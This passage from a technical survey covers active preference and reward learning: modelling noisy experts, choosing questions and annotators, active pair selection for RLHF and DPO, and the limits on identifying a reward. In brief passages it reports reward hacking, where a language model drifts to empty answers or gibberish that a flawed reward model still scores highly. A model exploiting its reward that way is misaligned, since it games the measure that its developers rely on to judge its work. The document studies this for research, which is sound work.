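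The most consistent people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a system should trust their later answers, or they may have been tired and taking shortcuts, in which case it should trust the earlier ones. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right. Some people may not weigh features at all. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a qualitative study of the same kind of decision, describes people who mainly use rules of thumb. It suggests modelling them with explicit rules and using a weighted sum only where the rules don't settle the case.

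A system can learn rewards from irrational people if it models their irrationality correctly. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), irrational behaviour sometimes even made the reward easier to infer. Wrongly assuming ordinary Bradley–Terry-style noise hurt inference far more than the irrationality itself. In one example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead walks to a small nearby reward because a much larger one is too far off to notice. A system that assumes the person saw both infers that the two rewards are nearly equal.

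In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that when a system learns from demonstrations, its model of the person can be almost exactly right in every situation and still lead it to infer a reward with more than half the largest possible squared error. Their proof altered the person's behaviour only at the actions in the recorded demonstrations, so that those actions became strong evidence for a reward the system would never infer from them. Such a construction requires an adversary who knows the data in advance.

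Their second result is more encouraging:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person.

Here c measures how sharply each observed action distinguishes one reward from another, and the model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and actual behaviour. The bound held in simulated grid worlds and a lunar lander game with several kinds of bias. It also held with a policy trained to imitate ten human players, where the reward error fell steadily as the model of the person improved. The bound doesn't apply directly to comparisons, because it requires every observation to be informative about all the weights, and a comparison is informative only about the combination of weights on which its two executions differ.

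### Do well-chosen questions make the errors worse?

In Hong and colleagues' worst case, the errors occur in exactly the cases the system observes. A system that chooses its own questions might cause this without any adversary, if the questions it selects as most informative are the ones people answer least accurately.

A wrong noise level can have this effect. In the plate example, a robot with β set to 20 would expect 0.86 bits of information from a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s, nearly as much as the 0.99 bits from a choice between 2 and 8 m/s. If the person's true β is 1, the first question provides almost no information. So a robot that overestimates its owner's reliability gives random answers too much weight and also asks more of the questions that produce them.

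Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested the worry more broadly in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. They started from evidence such as that in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier kidney study. They report that people in that study gave varying answers to some repeated pairs 10 to 18% of the time. Keswani and colleagues simulated people who departed from the usual assumptions in various ways, asked each up to 50 questions, and compared choosing questions by information gain with choosing them at random.

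| How the simulated people departed from the assumptions | Information gain compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Noise added to the difference in reward | Better, even with heavy noise |
| Weights that vary from question to question | About the same, unless the variation was small |
| One change of weights, five features | Usually ahead again within 10 to 20 questions |
| One late change of weights, ten features | About the same or worse |
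| If–then rules instead of a weighted sum | Slightly better with many features, no better with few |
| Use of features the system couldn't see | Better, but less so the more features were missing |

The first two rows differ in whether the system can reduce the effect of the noise. If the noise has a fixed size, the system can make a question easier by choosing options that differ more. But if the weights themselves vary, a bigger difference also magnifies the noise, and the only easy questions left are those whose answers the system can already predict.

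When a person's weights change, active learning performs worse because it chose its earlier questions to identify preferences the person no longer has. The simulated system assumed that preferences were fixed, so it counted old answers as much as new ones. A system that discounted old answers would probably recover faster, but it would learn more slowly from people with stable preferences.

There is also good evidence that active learning doesn't always seek out the hardest cases. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, questions chosen by information gain led to slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions. Keswani and colleagues tested both information gain and a form of uncertainty sampling, and only information gain kept its advantage over random questions under heavy noise. The danger therefore comes mainly from scores that ignore the expert's uncertainty and from answer models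 that misjudge it badly. A designer can check for the second problem by repeating a few questions, as the kidney researchers did, and comparing how often people change their answers with how often the model predicts they will.

### Choosing whom to ask

Systems that learn from many people often treat the feedback as if it came from one person. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) cites three well-known language-model projects that did this, even though their annotators and researchers disagreed 23 to 37% of the time.

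When experts differ in reliability, asking the most reliable one can be a mistake. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows why. Suppose the robot already knows that A is better than B, but not by how much. A perfectly reliable expert chooses A whatever the size of the gap, so the robot learns nothing from the answer. An expert who sometimes errs will err more often when the gap is small, so the robot can learn about the gap from their answers. If the gap is equally likely to be 1 or 5 points, one answer from an expert with β = 1 provides 0.13 bits of information about it.

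The information one answer gives about the size of a gap is proportional to β² × p × (1 − p), where p is the expert's chance of choosing the better option. For a given gap, an expert who chooses the better option about 92% of the time gives the most information. Barnett and colleagues' method asks the expert whose answer is expected to reduce the error in the belief the most. It requires each expert's β in advance.

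The advantage of noisy experts would probably shrink if the system also chose its questions well, instead of drawing pairs at random as Barnett and colleagues did. A reliable expert can reveal how large one gap is by comparing it with another, for instance by choosing between a path that passes slightly closer to the laptop and one that passes much closer to the person.

Freedman and colleagues also let the system choose when to ask. Each day in their main test, the system either recommends one of three conferences to a student or asks one of three professors to compare two types of paper, which uses up a day on which the student could have read a paper. One professor answers at random, one is right barely more than half the time, and one is almost always right. A planner that chose both when and whom to ask earned more reward over 1,000 steps than one that was assigned a professor at random,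 which typically failed to find the best conference. It also beat systems that asked during a fixed period at the start, but those systems asked only the professor who was barely better than chance, so the comparison was lopsided.

An expert may also be reliable on some subjects and not on others. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) therefore chooses the conversation and the annotator together, using a model in which each annotator's reliability depends on the context. It picks the pair that should leave the smallest volume of plausible reward parameters (a D-optimal design). In its experiments, this worked better than actively choosing only the conversations, only the annotators, or neither.

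### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) saves people's time by limiting the questions after each run to the actions the agent is most uncertain about. A system can similarly divide work between a cheap judge and an expensive one.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, combine a fast reward model with a language model that reasons at length before it gives a verdict. On a hard test of whether judges can see past an answer's style to its content, a leading reward model of the time was right 46.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9% of the time, but using it for every comparison during training would be far too slow. The system therefore gives each pair of answers the score

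uncertainty = √(1 + λ × φᵀΣφ)

and sends the pair to the stronger judge if the score exceeds a threshold. Here φ is a list of numbers describing the pair, Σ is a matrix that makes the score high for pairs unlike the training data, and λ is a scaling constant.

The score deliberately ignores whether the predicted preference is close to 50:50, because when two answers are equally good, even a stronger judge can't pick a better one. With the same number of calls to the judge, this method predicted preferences more accurately than sending pairs at random, and it also gave better results when used to train a language model.

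The method never sends the stronger judge a pair that resembles the training data, even if the reward model has learned to evaluate such pairs incorrectly. It also treats the judge's verdict as reliable, which is reasonable for factual errors but less so for questions on which people disagree.

### When experts want different things

These ways of choosing a judge assume that the judges share a goal and differ only in how well they judge it. Freedman and colleagues state this assumption and leave conflicts of values to social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences. If the assumption is false, a learner that infers a single objective can assign high probability to one that the group doesn't share.

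Suppose two people share the kitchen, each matching one of the robot's two hypotheses, and they answer the coffee question equally often. They choose path A in 57% of the comparisons, and it has the higher average reward. But each hypothesis assumes a single owner, and the "B" answers count so heavily against the first hypothesis that they outweigh the slightly more frequent "A" answers. After thousands of answers, the robot is practically certain that the owner cares about the laptop, so it takes path B.

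With a belief over continuous weights, the learner would avoid that mistake. It would estimate that A is better than B by 0.3 points, which reproduces the 57% but describes neither person. The estimate is also below 0.5, the average of their true differences, because strong preferences have a limited effect on choice probabilities. With more than two paths, a single estimate generally can't even reproduce the choice rates. Freedman and colleagues cite a proof that no single model of this kind can represent a mixture of people with different rewards.

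*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) criticises an earlier method for pooling every survey respondent's choices into one set of scores for patients, even though the respondents' preferences varied greatly.

When a robot's belief is split evenly between two objectives, it could be unsure which one its owner has, or half the household could have one objective and half the other. Asking more questions resolves the uncertainty in the first case but not the second. To tell the two cases apart, the robot has to record who gave each answer and keep a separate belief for each person, or at least estimate what share of people has each objective.

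The system then has to choose a path for the whole household. Averaging the rewards favours path A, a vote produces a tie, and taking turns gives each person their preferred path half the time. The system also can't tell from comparisons whether a person has strong preferences or merely answers consistently. Unless it fixes a common scale for everyone's rewards, averaging will give more weight to whoever answers more consistently.

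## Does choosing the questions beat random sampling for neural reward models?

Most of the beliefs described so far are over a few weights or a list of formulas. The reward model behind a language assistant is a neural network with billions of parameters, far too many for an exact belief. Developers also collect tens of thousands of comparisons, so even random questions cover a wide range of cases. Random sampling needs no estimate of uncertainty, and experiments on language models have given mixed results on whether more elaborate methods beat it.

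### Training a language model on comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers that a language model has written to the same prompt. A reward model learns to predict their choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise

average reward − λ × (distance from the original language model).

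The distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and λ sets its weight. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, explain that without this second term, the language model can end up writing gibberish that the reward model scores highly. They also estimate that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, would take one person about four years of full-time work.

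Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. The language model that maximises the formula above gives each answer its original probability multiplied by exp(reward / λ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Any fine-tuned model therefore has an implied reward, which, up to a constant for each prompt, is

implied reward = λ × log(new probability / original probability).

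DPO puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry model and adjusts the language model to maximize the probability of people's recorded choices. Suppose λ is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one. The implied rewards then differ by 0.14, which gives the recorded choice a probability of only 0.53, so training keeps raising the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's.

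Both methods can work offline, using labels that the developer collects once, or online, where the latest version of the language model generates the answers for the next comparisons.

### Several networks in place of one

The answer to the apple question is unpredictable because the owner has no preference. Statisticians call such noise in the answers aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data would remove, for instance when a network has seen no similar examples.

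Disagreement among several networks, as in ReQueST, reveals the epistemic part of the uncertainty, which a single network's prediction doesn't separate out. Suppose every network predicts 50:50 for one pair, while for another pair half of them predict 90:10 and half predict 10:90. The average is 50:50 both times, but the variance of the predictions is 0 for the first pair and 0.16 for the second. Choosing the pair with the highest variance is a common shortcut for maximizing information gain. In the kitchen example, the variance is 0 for the apple question, 0.09 for the coffee question and 0.25 for the perfect question, which ranks them correctly.

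The simplest way to get several networks is to train an ensemble, whose members start from different random weights or learn from different samples of the data. This takes a lot of compute for large models. The members also usually start from the same pretrained language model, so they may be too similar for comparing them to reveal much.

A last-layer approximation takes less compute. The designer freezes every layer of the network except the last, so the network turns each answer into a fixed list of features and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The system can then keep a belief over the weights, as the coffee robot does, but this belief leaves out uncertainty about the features.

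*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra input that selects one of many plausible reward functions. The model has 100 pairs of small networks on top of a large shared one. One network in each pair has random weights that never change, and the other learns to make the total fit the labels. Training cancels out the random differences between pairs where there are plenty of labels, but elsewhere the differences remain and the predictions vary from pair to pair. The small networks add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

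The filter in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* builds and updates its compressed belief in three steps:

1. Train the network on a few labelled comparisons, and record its parameters along the way.
2. Find the 200 directions that best capture how the parameters moved, and confine the belief to them.
3. After each label, update this belief with an extended Kalman filter, which treats the network as roughly linear near the current best estimate.

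The belief needs a table of 40,000 variances and covariances. The test networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, and a full table for just the weights between those layers would have nearly 17 million entries. The filter also processes each label only once, while the other methods in the comparison retrained on all the labels collected so far.

On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each, the filter predicted preferences at least as well as four alternatives, including an ensemble of five networks and a last-layer method. It trained about five times as fast as the ensemble. Information gain was the only acquisition function that did at least as well as random sampling for all five methods. But policies trained on the rewards from any of the actively trained methods performed about equally well, so the better reward models didn't lead to better behaviour.

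Most of these labels were synthetic. With labels from crowd workers, none of the methods predicted preferences well, which the researchers attribute to differences between the workers. The researchers also leave open whether the filter would work for reward models as large as a language model.

### From Atari games to summaries

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used an ensemble to choose which clips of simulated robots and Atari games to compare. Gleave and Irving report that this made learning more efficient in about three quarters of the tasks, though the benefit varied greatly between tasks.

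Gleave and Irving then tried a similar approach on language models, using 92,858 comparisons that people had already made between summaries of Reddit posts. For each question, the learner drew 16 of these comparisons at random and got the label for the one that scored highest, until it had 4,096 labels. They scored comparisons by uncertainty sampling, by the variance across the ensemble, and by a form of Thompson sampling that favors the summaries one randomly picked ensemble member rates highest. Over five runs, none of these did significantly better than choosing at random.

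To find out why, they trained a model on all the human labels and used it as an artificial expert whose answer probabilities they knew exactly. A good ensemble's members should disagree most about the pairs on which its predictions are furthest from the expert's. The correlation between disagreement and error rose slowly with ensemble size, from 0.25 for three members to 0.36 for 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so it measured total uncertainty properly, but not how much of it more data would remove. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model.

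Choosing the questions may also have had little room to improve accuracy. A model of the same size trained on every available comparison agreed with people on only 62% of test pairs, where guessing would score 50%. Because that range is so narrow, two ways of picking 4,096 labels would probably score similarly.

### A tenfold saving with simulated feedback

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a much better result in 2026 with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers. The system chose for comparison the pair whose predicted preference varied most across its 100 reward functions. After every 64 comparisons, it updated both the reward model and the language model.

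One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so comparing them could only have revealed a preference in wording. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

With fewer than 20,000 labels, this system matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000, but the tenfold saving doesn't measure the effect of choosing questions alone, because the system also learned online. The offline learner only compared answers from the original language model, and these comparisons became less relevant as training changed the model. A fairer baseline is a third version, which also learned online but compared two of the 16 answers at random. Asghari and colleagues plot its results separately and conclude that online learning and the choice of pairs each bring enormous gains,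 but they give a figure only for the two combined.

A simulator answered all the questions in place of people. It was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. Using a larger model makes the test more demanding, because its preferences are more complex than the Gemma model can easily represent. But its answers follow the Bradley–Terry model and don't reflect the effects of fatigue or changes of mind. The same simulator also scored the finished language models, so they scored better for matching its preferences, including any that people don't share.

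The paper's projected thousandfold saving comes from fitting curves of the form

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b),

where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants for each method. If the saving is tenfold at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the active method as for the offline one. A ratio of 2.0 would halve the projected saving. The projection also extends the offline curve from 200,000 labels to a billion, 5,000 times beyond the data.

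### Uncertain pairs made worse training data

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of choosing pairs from the other changes much better. The study collected answers to each prompt from 30 open-weight language models and compared rules for choosing which two a language-model judge would label. It used each resulting dataset to fine-tune an eight-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model.

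The table shows improvements over the starting model, which averaged 0.506 on four benchmarks of mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness and general quality. The reward models started at 0.290 on the RewardBench 2 test. Differences below 0.008 in the first column of scores and 0.02 in the second could be due to chance.

| Rule for choosing the pair | Answers to judge per prompt | Gain after DPO | Gain of the reward model |
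|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain preference (InfoMax) | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two likely winners (DTS) | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| A likely winner and its closest rival (MaxMinLCB) | 2 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| A likely winner and a likely loser (DRTS) | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
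| Best of four random answers and one of the others | 4 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| Answers from a large and a small Qwen model | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| Original UltraFeedback pairs | – | 0.037 | 0.295 |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs was clearly worse than random sampling for DPO. It was slightly better for the reward model, but the advantage fell just short of the threshold. DRTS and DeltaUCB, the two rules that select for a large gap in quality, beat random sampling on both measures. With 5,000 to 10,000 labels, they produced better language models than 60,000 random pairs. They saved fewer labels for reward models, which needed about 40,000 to match training on the complete original dataset.

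Two of the benchmarks, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2, accounted for more than four fifths of DRTS's lead over random sampling after DPO. The gains in mathematics and instruction-following were much smaller.

DPO's arithmetic helps explain why gaps matter. At the start of training the new and original probabilities are the same, so DPO gives every recorded choice a probability of 1/2. Each label then pushes the model towards the chosen answer with a force proportional to 1 − 1/2. If the judge prefers answer A with probability p, the average push towards A is

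½ × p − ½ × (1 − p) = p − ½.

On average, a pair on which the judge is split 50:50 doesn't push the model either way, while a 90:10 pair pushes it four times as hard as a 60:40 pair. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for whole prompts. The size of DPO's update has an upper limit proportional to the cube root of the prompt's preference variance. This variance measures how far the predicted choices between the prompt's possible answers lie from 50:50. For example, "Are you an AI assistant?" has a low variance because nearly all the answers amount to "yes".

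This variance differs from the one Asghari and colleagues use. They look for a single pair on which many reward functions disagree, whereas Guo and colleagues look for a prompt whose answers differ a lot in quality according to one reward model. Guo and colleagues got a better result by training on only the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest preference variance than by training on all of them. They describe UltraFeedback's labels as human, but the labels come from a language model.

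DPO uses each labelled pair both to learn what people prefer and to train the language model, but the best pairs for one purpose may be poor for the other. The DeepMind system avoids this conflict by collecting labels on pairs where its reward functions disagree, then training the language model partly on the highest- and lowest-scoring of its 16 answers. Those answers need no labels because the reward model scores them.

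The InfoMax rule may also have been at a disadvantage because it measures the uncertainty in each answer's reward separately and adds the two. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so two networks can give every answer a different score and still predict the same preferences. Unlike the variance of the predicted preference, InfoMax would count those different scores as uncertainty.

### Random sampling in online DPO

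*Random Is Hard to Beat* tested one active method in online DPO, on four models with up to seven billion parameters. The method first picks the prompts to which the language model gives the most varied answers. Among those, it picks the answer pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. Either a reward model or a model from the GPT-5 family judged the answers, and the tasks covered harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions.

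Random sampling gave a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, however, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its starting version in 85% of comparisons after random sampling and 66% after active selection.

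The active method's clearest benefit was stability. When Gemma-2B learned harmlessness from DeBERTa, a weak reward model, random sampling reduced its accuracy on standard benchmarks by an average of 12 percentage points because some runs collapsed. Active selection reduced it by only 0.4 points. The differences were smaller with stronger models, and in one task active selection caused a collapse that did not occur with random sampling.

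A cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds without it. The extra time matters when an automatic judge supplies the labels almost for free. If people had to compare the answers, three minutes of computing might be a small part of the cost, but active selection would still have to bring some benefit to justify it.

The active method has little in common with DeepMind's and doesn't estimate epistemic uncertainty. Varied answers to a prompt may only mean that there are many equally good ways to respond. A large difference in implied reward means the language model already strongly favours one of the two answers, so the label is easy to predict under the Bradley–Terry model. The method's failure is therefore weak evidence against methods that do estimate epistemic uncertainty.

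### What could reconcile the results

| | Asghari and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues | *Random Is Hard to Beat* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs selected | Reward functions disagree most | Large plausible gap in quality | Varied prompts, then large implied gap |
| Source of the answers | The model in training | 30 different models | The model in training |
| Training method | Online, with a reward model | DPO on a finished dataset | Online DPO |
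| Baseline for the main result | Offline RLHF | Random pairs from the same answers | Random pairs, also online |
| Judge | Simulator based on Gemini | Language model | Reward models and GPT-5 models |
| Main result | Under 20,000 labels match 200,000 | 5,000–10,000 labels beat 60,000 | No consistent gain |

Part of the disagreement comes from the baselines. Random sampling in the third experiment already used online learning, whereas DeepMind's tenfold saving includes the gain from online learning. The training method also differs. Asghari and colleagues couldn't get competitive results when they updated the language model without a reward model, so their finding may not carry over to online DPO.

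The pool of answers probably explains much of the gap-seeking rules' success. Thirty models of different sizes from 12 families produce both excellent and terrible answers, and a random pair often won't include one of each. Sixteen attempts by one model are more alike, so the rules have fewer large gaps to find, and the attempts are already the kind of answer that the model needs feedback on.

The measures of success differ too. In one run with Gemma-2B, answers averaged 206 characters at the start, but by step 500 all 16 sampled answers were empty. The reward model that served as judge still scored the empty answers above the starting model's answers more than 70% of the time. A method that learns such a judge's preferences faster could produce empty answers sooner, so a win rate means little without a separate check on the answers. Melikidze and colleagues used separate benchmarks, which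 makes their positive result more convincing.

Even a pair with high epistemic uncertainty may do nothing to improve the language model. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows this with three possible answers, one worth 1 point and two worth nothing. It analyses an optimistic method, which favours answers that might be much better than a reference answer. If the good answer is the reference and hasn't come up yet, the method favours the other two because their difference from it is so uncertain. But the method draws both sides of each comparison from the answers it favours, so it keeps comparing the two worthless answers with each other and never resolves that uncertainty.

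Li and Yan prove that the method has at least a 16% chance of staying far from the best policy for exp(r / λ) / 2 rounds, where r is the range of possible rewards. If r is 1 and λ is 0.02, a typical setting in practice, that is more than 10²¹ rounds. Comparing every answer with one from a fixed reference model doesn't solve the problem either. If the reference model is poor, the new answer nearly always wins, and the labels give little information about which of the good answers is best. Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current version of the language model with one from the previous version, so that the standard rises during training. Their guarantee covers a single prompt with a finite list of answers.

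### What optimal design can guarantee

Several methods for choosing preference data borrow from optimal experimental design. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, as in a last-layer approximation. A D-optimal design minimizes the volume of the region of plausible weights, and a G-optimal design minimizes the largest uncertainty about the difference in reward within any pair.

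Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that both can waste labels. If the goal is to predict which answer people prefer in every pair, it doesn't matter whether one answer is better by 3 points or by 5. The learner should concentrate on pairs for which either answer could still be the better one. Their simple version asks about the pair with the highest value of

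(margin of error in the estimated difference) − (size of the estimated difference).

A pair with a negative score is settled, because the whole range of plausible differences lies on one side of zero.

Suppose there are 20 pairs, each of which tests a separate feature. The answers differ by 1 point in 19 of the pairs and by 0.1 in the last. The number of labels needed to settle a pair is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the square of the difference, so the last pair needs about 100 times as many as each of the others. If an easy pair needs one unit of labels, a G-optimal learner uses about 20 × 100 = 2,000 units, because it spreads its labels almost evenly and gives every pair about as many as the hardest one needs. Zhao and Jun's method stops asking about the easy pairs once it has settled them, so it needs only about 120 units.

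For a more elaborate version, they prove a limit on the number of labels that depends on how hard the particular problem is. Its leading term is the smallest achievable value, over all ways of dividing up the labels, of

largest value over all pairs of (uncertainty about the difference)² / (true difference)².

They also prove that no reliable method can do much better than this term when the differences in reward are small. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the term is at most about 19 times the theoretical minimum if no difference exceeds 5 points, and at most about 2,750 times the minimum if none exceeds 10.

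The full limit is far too high to predict how many labels a project will need. For a problem the size of Zhao and Jun's synthetic test, which had 100 pairs and 15 features, the formula for the warm-up stage alone gives more than six million labels at 95% confidence, so they tested a practical version instead. The proof also assumes that the learner can ask about the same pair repeatedly and get independent answers. It further assumes that no pair is an exact tie, since the learner would never settle a real tie like the apple question.

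The advice to concentrate on close calls and the rules that look for large gaps have different goals, so the success of those rules need not contradict the advice. Zhao and Jun want a reward model that gets every comparison right, even when the answer matters little. When the goal is a better language model, that model can improve a great deal by learning to avoid its worst answers, even if the reward model can't rank its best ones.

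### Labels from people, and what developers do

Zhao and Jun also tested their simple method on Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They froze a small Gemma model and trained only a final layer on its features, choosing 50 comparisons at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, their method predicted held-out human choices better than random sampling and four other methods. The D-optimal method did well early and then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and almost caught up. When the reward models were used to pick the best of eight answers to new prompts, Zhao and Jun's method again did better, though some of the differences could have been due to chance.

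Gleave and Irving found the opposite for summaries, also with human labels. A plausible reason is that uncertainty can be calculated fairly accurately for a frozen network with one trainable layer, but not for an ensemble of fine-tuned copies. The tasks and models also differ, so the comparison can't establish whether this is the reason.

In both cases, the learner chose among comparisons that people had already made, and the three large experiments of 2026 used automatic judges. None of these studies tested how people respond to pairs that a system selects for them. If those pairs are unusually long or hard to tell apart, people may take longer over each one and make more mistakes, and the reduction in labels would then overstate the reduction in time. Bıyık and colleagues asked people how easy their robot's questions were, but those questions were about short movements.

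Developers of open language models have often chosen answer pairs by applying the same rule to every prompt, regardless of uncertainty. Melikidze and colleagues name Zephyr, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 as examples. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, developers used an even simpler rule that needs no judge. It pairs an answer from a large model with one from a small model of the same family and assumes the large model's answer is better.

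In the Qwen row of the table above, this rule produced the highest average score after DPO without any labels, though its reward model was by far the worst and its advantage disappeared under two other training methods. For a developer who uses DPO on everyday tasks, active selection therefore has to beat this rule as well as random sampling. It has a better chance in specialist fields and in languages with little data, where a larger model's answer may be no more reliable than a smaller one's.

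## What can well-chosen questions fail to reveal?

Better questions reduce the number of answers a system needs, but some things stay hidden however many answers it collects. Two explanations of an expert's judgements may predict the same answers, or the correct explanation may not be among those the system considers. Asking a question can also change how the expert answers it.

### Different rewards, identical answers

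Suppose the coffee robot's reward function gives 3 extra points for picking up the cup and takes away 3 points for setting it down. Every complete execution does both, so the totals don't change and neither do the owner's choices. This is an example of potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to each state and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

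Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The added terms cancel along an execution, except those for the first and last states.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what else comparisons cannot determine. They assume unlimited answers that follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known rationality coefficient. Comparisons of complete executions then determine the reward function except for potential shaping (where Φ has the same value in every starting state) and the rewards of moves that no execution can reach. If people judge a clip by adding up its rewards, comparing short clips also rules out potential shaping, because a clip that ends with the cup in the air gains the 3 points without losing them again. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement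 Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that the reward is easier to identify if people judge a clip by its regret instead.

Barnett and colleagues showed that an expert's mistakes reveal how large a difference in reward is, which matters when a robot faces a risky choice. Suppose hot coffee is worth 10 points, a spill is worth 0, and lukewarm coffee is somewhere in between. A perfect expert ranks the three outcomes in the same order whether lukewarm coffee is worth 9 points or 1. But the right choice depends on that value if one route is slow and always delivers lukewarm coffee, while another is fast and delivers hot coffee 80% of the time but spills it the other 20%. The fast route is worth 8 points on average, so the slow route is better if lukewarm coffee is worth 9 points and much worse if it is worth 1.

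Potential shaping is harmless if the robot only needs the best policy, because it never changes which policy is best. Unreachable moves are also harmless while they stay unreachable, but they can matter in a new environment, as with the food robot's pear.

Demonstrations reveal less about the reward than comparisons do. Suppose carrying the cup quickly causes a spill 10% of the time. An expert who plans for this cares only about the average reward, so the expert's demonstrations would be the same under rewards of 10 for a safe delivery and −20 for a spill as under rewards of 5 and 25, because both average 7. On a slippery floor where half the fast runs end in a spill, the averages become −5 and 15. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on an action's outcome, the learned reward can be essentially arbitrary wherever the new environment responds differently to an action. Comparisons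 avoid this problem because the expert can compare a run that spilled with one that didn't.

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so they don't show whether the best path is good or only the least bad. *ResponseRank* (2025), a method that also learns how strong preferences are, points out that rewards can be compared only between items linked by a chain of comparisons. If an expert compares coffee paths only with each other and knife paths only with each other, the robot can't tell whether its worst coffee path is worse than its worst knife path. A few comparisons across the two tasks would fix this.

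If the reward varies, for instance because people disagree, comparisons can't separate its average from its spread, because doubling both leaves every choice probability the same. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that two absolute judgements of each answer are enough to determine both. For example, if the reward follows a bell curve and exceeds 0 for 84% of people and 1 for 50%, its average and standard deviation must both be 1.

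### Changing the environment

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate ambiguity that never affects behaviour, such as the units of the reward, from ambiguity that further experiments can remove. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest route to square x. Square y is on some of those routes, so this behaviour doesn't reveal whether y has any value. Observing the agent in a maze with different walls shows that it does. In another maze, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 20%, y must be worth at least about 21% as much as x, because 0.8⁷ is about 0.21.

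They also tested how wrong a learner's estimates can be when it learns from a single maze. In a 10-by-10 grid, one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even with the best single maze they tried, the learner's estimate for at least one square was typically wrong by more than 5 points.

A learner with complete control over the tasks can do far better. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) let the expert choose in every state between staying there and moving to a reference state worth 0. The learner adds a known bonus or penalty for staying, so the expert's choice shows whether the state's own reward plus that amount is positive. Each demonstration halves the range of possible rewards in every state at once. If the rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine all of them to within 0.01.

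This count understates the expert's work. One demonstration includes a choice in every state, so each demonstration of a task with 1,000 states requires 1,000 correct choices. The learner must also be able to change the environment at will.

A more practical result, from Amin and colleagues, is that a robot that can't choose its tasks may never identify the reward, but it can make only a limited number of serious mistakes. The robot proposes a policy for each new task, and the expert demonstrates a better one only if the proposal is worse than the best policy by more than a tolerance ε. If the reward has d unknown weights, the number of such corrections is at most proportional to d² × log(d/ε), even if an adversary picks the tasks.

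### Preference or mistake?

These results assume that the learner knows how the expert's goals produce their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns that reward into behaviour, including every bias and mistake. Many combinations produce the same behaviour. If the owner always carries coffee in a wide arc around the laptop, all of these explanations fit:

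| What the owner wants | How the owner acts on it |
|---|---|
| To protect the laptop | Competently |
| To soak the laptop | By reliably doing the opposite of what would work |
| Nothing at all | By moving in an arc regardless |
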